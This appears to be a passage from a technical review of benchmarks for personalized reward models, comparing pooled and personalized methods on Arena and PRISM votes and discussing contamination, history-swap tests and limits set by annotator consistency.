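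A pooled score of 71% is surprisingly high for pairs that are supposed to divide reasonable people. If people who sent the same prompt split evenly between the two answers, a pooled model could beat 50% only by luck. The score implies that, on an average pair, roughly 70% or more of the people who would send that prompt prefer the same answer. Some of that agreement may be personal, since a pooled model can adapt to the prompt, as it may have done in PRISM-X.

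### Newer methods and the baselines they use

Alibaba's P-GenRM has the highest published scores here on both halves. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compare it with a strong pooled model, while Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compare their EpiPersona with a weak one. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Arena, pooled | Arena, personalized | PRISM, pooled | PRISM, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
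| SynthesizeMe, 70B | 71.5 | 72.2 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| P-GenRM, 8B | 67.2 | 72.7 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 70B | 71.1 | 73.4 | 63.4 | 66.2 |
| EpiPersona, 3B | 51.9 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| EpiPersona, 8B | 54.1 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.5 |

On Arena, the 8B version of P-GenRM scores 5.5 points higher than the pooled model it is compared with, a difference of about 16 votes. At 70B, the lead shrinks to 2.3 points. Averaging many scores and using information from similar users raised the 8B version to 75.9% on Arena and 68.1% on PRISM.

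This is the best evidence so far that a user's history can add information beyond what the crowd prefers. But P-GenRM also differs from the pooled model in that it reasons in writing before it scores an answer, which it learned to do from examples written by o3, a strong OpenAI model. A fairer comparison would be with the same model trained in the same way without any user history.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in a preliminary test on 15% of the PRISM data, using o3, a strong judge, throughout. It scored 62.4% with no user information, 63.3% with demographics, and 64.2% with the participant's own description of how a chatbot should behave. When o3 also received an inferred persona and the participant's ratings of which qualities matter, it scored 66.2%, about four points higher than with no user information.

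EpiPersona's lead depends on which pooled model it is compared with. It beats the one in its own paper by up to eight points, but Ryan and colleagues had already trained pooled models of the same sizes that score 9 to 11 points higher than EpiPersona on Arena and one to six points higher on PRISM. EpiPersona's comparison omits those scores. Its own pooled model probably learned only from the small filtered training group. If so, the gap between the two 8B pooled models on Arena, 54% for EpiPersona's and 68% for Ryan and colleagues', is a rough estimate of how much accuracy the discarded votes would add. A second version of EpiPersona writes a description of the user for a judge to read, and it raised one judge's Arena score from 64.4% to 66.1%.

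*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) adapts a reward model to each user's past votes when the model is used. It includes a shared, non-personalized baseline, but its users are simulated or constructed, so its results don't show whether the method would beat a shared model on real votes.

Even a reward model with a real lead on this benchmark might not work better in practice. *Personalized RewardBench* found, in a small comparison, that accuracy on PersonalRewardBench barely predicted which reward models led to better answers.

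### When personalized methods help or harm

How much personalization can improve predictions depends on the people whose choices are being predicted. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the "room for personalization" as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and how consistently people repeat their own choices. If a pooled model predicts 70% of someone's choices and that person would repeat only 80% of them, the gap is 10 percentage points, so even perfect knowledge of their past choices would add little.

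Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. The users in P-SOUPS are invented and have opposite tastes. Each simulated user in PersonalLLM is a single reward model here, not a mixture of them. The third dataset has real people, the five most active annotators in a study of Reddit summaries. The table gives results with the most training data, and its last column is for a method that learns a representation of each user while training on everyone's choices.

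| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pooled model | Separate model per user | Shared model with user representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| Reddit summaries | 49% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

Personalization helped a great deal where the designers had built in disagreement, but much less with the real annotators, for whom separate models did slightly worse than the pooled one. With only 1,000 training examples, both personalized approaches in the table scored lower on the Reddit data than the pooled model, at 56% and 57% against 59%. A method that does well on simulated users may therefore make results worse when real users provide little data and mostly agree.

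Results for individual users differ widely from the averages. One PersonalLLM user had unusual tastes, and the pooled model predicted only 35% of that user's choices. GPO raised this to 81% but lowered accuracy for another user from 82% to 46%. The separate models reached 71% for the unusual user and lowered accuracy by no more than five points for anyone else.

Dong and colleagues also report losses of up to 20% on general tests of safety and reasoning, which they call a "personalization tax". The losses seem to come from training on the preference data at all, and personalization reduced them. Training separate models on P-SOUPS lowered the safety score from 92% to 82%, while training a pooled model on the same data lowered it to 70%. The pooled model also lost more on PersonalLLM.

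### Newer models may have trained on the votes

The Arena votes have been public since 2023, so any model released later could have trained on them. Ryan and colleagues raise this possibility for Google's Gemini 2.5 models. With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% on Arena, compared with 63.2% for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding SynthesizeMe lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 66.4%. On PRISM, the two Gemini models scored about the same, and SynthesizeMe helped both.

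Google might have trained the newer model on these exact votes, in which case the model could partly recall the answers. Google might instead have trained it on other Arena votes, which would teach it what Arena's visitors like and make it, in effect, a pooled model. The newer model could also be a better judge. The scores are consistent with all three explanations, and the two models differ by only about 14 votes, from a single run of each. PRISM's data are public too, so it isn't a clean control.

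Contamination would distort the measured value of a user's history. A model trained on the test votes could predict them without that history, so personalization would look less useful than it is. If only the personalized model had been trained on them, personalization would look more useful than it is. Building the personalized and unpersonalized versions from the same underlying model reduces the second problem. A better solution is to test on unpublished votes, preferably from people who also have votes in the public release. If a model's lead over an older one disappeared on the unpublished votes, exposure to the public ones would be the likely cause.

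### Giving the model someone else's history

To check whether a model uses what it has learned about a user, researchers can replace that user's history with another user's and keep the target votes the same. If accuracy doesn't change, information specific to the user wasn't improving it. A drop is harder to interpret, because the wrong history may mislead the model.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much this matters. Their model predicts the category of a news article with the help of six earlier articles from the same user's history. They tested it on 323 users, with these results:

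| History the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, after training with histories | 74.5% |
| None, after training without histories | 77.1% |

Replacing the user's history with a random one lowered the score by 10.1 points. But a model with the right history scored only 2.3 points higher than one that had learned to work without any history, so the wrong history caused most of the drop. Removing the history only at test time also overstated its benefit, because the model had learned to rely on it.

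Much of the drop in score from swapping users came from the change of subject. When the model saw only the six category labels, without the articles, swapping users still produced 86% of the full drop. Romanova and colleagues then used other people's articles to build artificial histories that matched the user's own in category and wording. The model scored only 0.9 points higher with the user's own history than with these. For people whose data the model had not seen in training, the user's own history beat a similar user's by 0.65 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

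Sorting news is very different from choosing between chatbot answers, so these sizes may not carry over, but P-GenRM's results on PRISM look similar. With the user's own history it scored 65.3%, only two points above the pooled model. When it relied only on eight similar users, it scored 57.7%, a drop of almost eight points. The Arena results are more encouraging, because relying only on similar users worked about as well as the pooled model, and the user's own history worked clearly better.

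Some methods score almost the same when given another user's data. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) used GPO, VPL, PAL and other methods to select one of 64 chatbot-written explanations of why a person would like a product or place. They scored each selection from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with what that person had written. Most scores were between 0.15 and 0.27, and giving the trained methods another user's data changed their scores by at most 0.0008. Ma and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had written all 64 explanations from the user's profile, which left little personal information for the selection to use. Arena and PRISM answers were not written from user profiles, so a user's history should matter more there.

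A proper test for PersonalRewardBench would match each test user with a stranger who asked about similar subjects and had as many context votes. Researchers would then compare the model's score when given the user's own history, its score when given the stranger's history, and the score of an otherwise identical model trained without histories. We could say the model knows the user only if the first score was higher than the other two.

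PRISM is the better place to try this, because Arena could reveal only a large effect. If two versions of a model disagreed on 15% of the target votes, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 2.3 points on Arena and 0.7 on PRISM, before allowing for repeated votes by the same person.

### Individual users and the limit set by their own consistency

An accuracy averaged over users doesn't show which of them benefit, and three target votes per user are too few to tell. If the model's true accuracy were 70% for every user, 34% of users would still get a perfect score and 22% would score below half by chance.

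Romanova and colleagues show that such figures can mislead. In their data, with about five test items per user, the top tenth of users accounted for half of the total effect of swapping histories. The concentration was almost identical when they reshuffled the results so that every user had the same underlying effect, so it does not show that personalization matters to only a small group. They found weak signs that users really differed, but not enough to tell which ones.

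The ceiling on accuracy, which depends on how consistently people choose, is also unknown. Dong and colleagues doubt that people are more than 90% consistent, and they could not measure consistency for the Reddit annotators, the only real people in their study. The repeat votes in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would put the ceiling for predicting a single choice at about 80%. If the same were true of Arena's voters, the pooled 70B model, at 71%, would be about nine points below the ceiling, and P-GenRM's best score would already have closed about half that gap. The 80% estimate comes from very few people judging different material, so the remaining room for improvement could be much larger or close to nothing.
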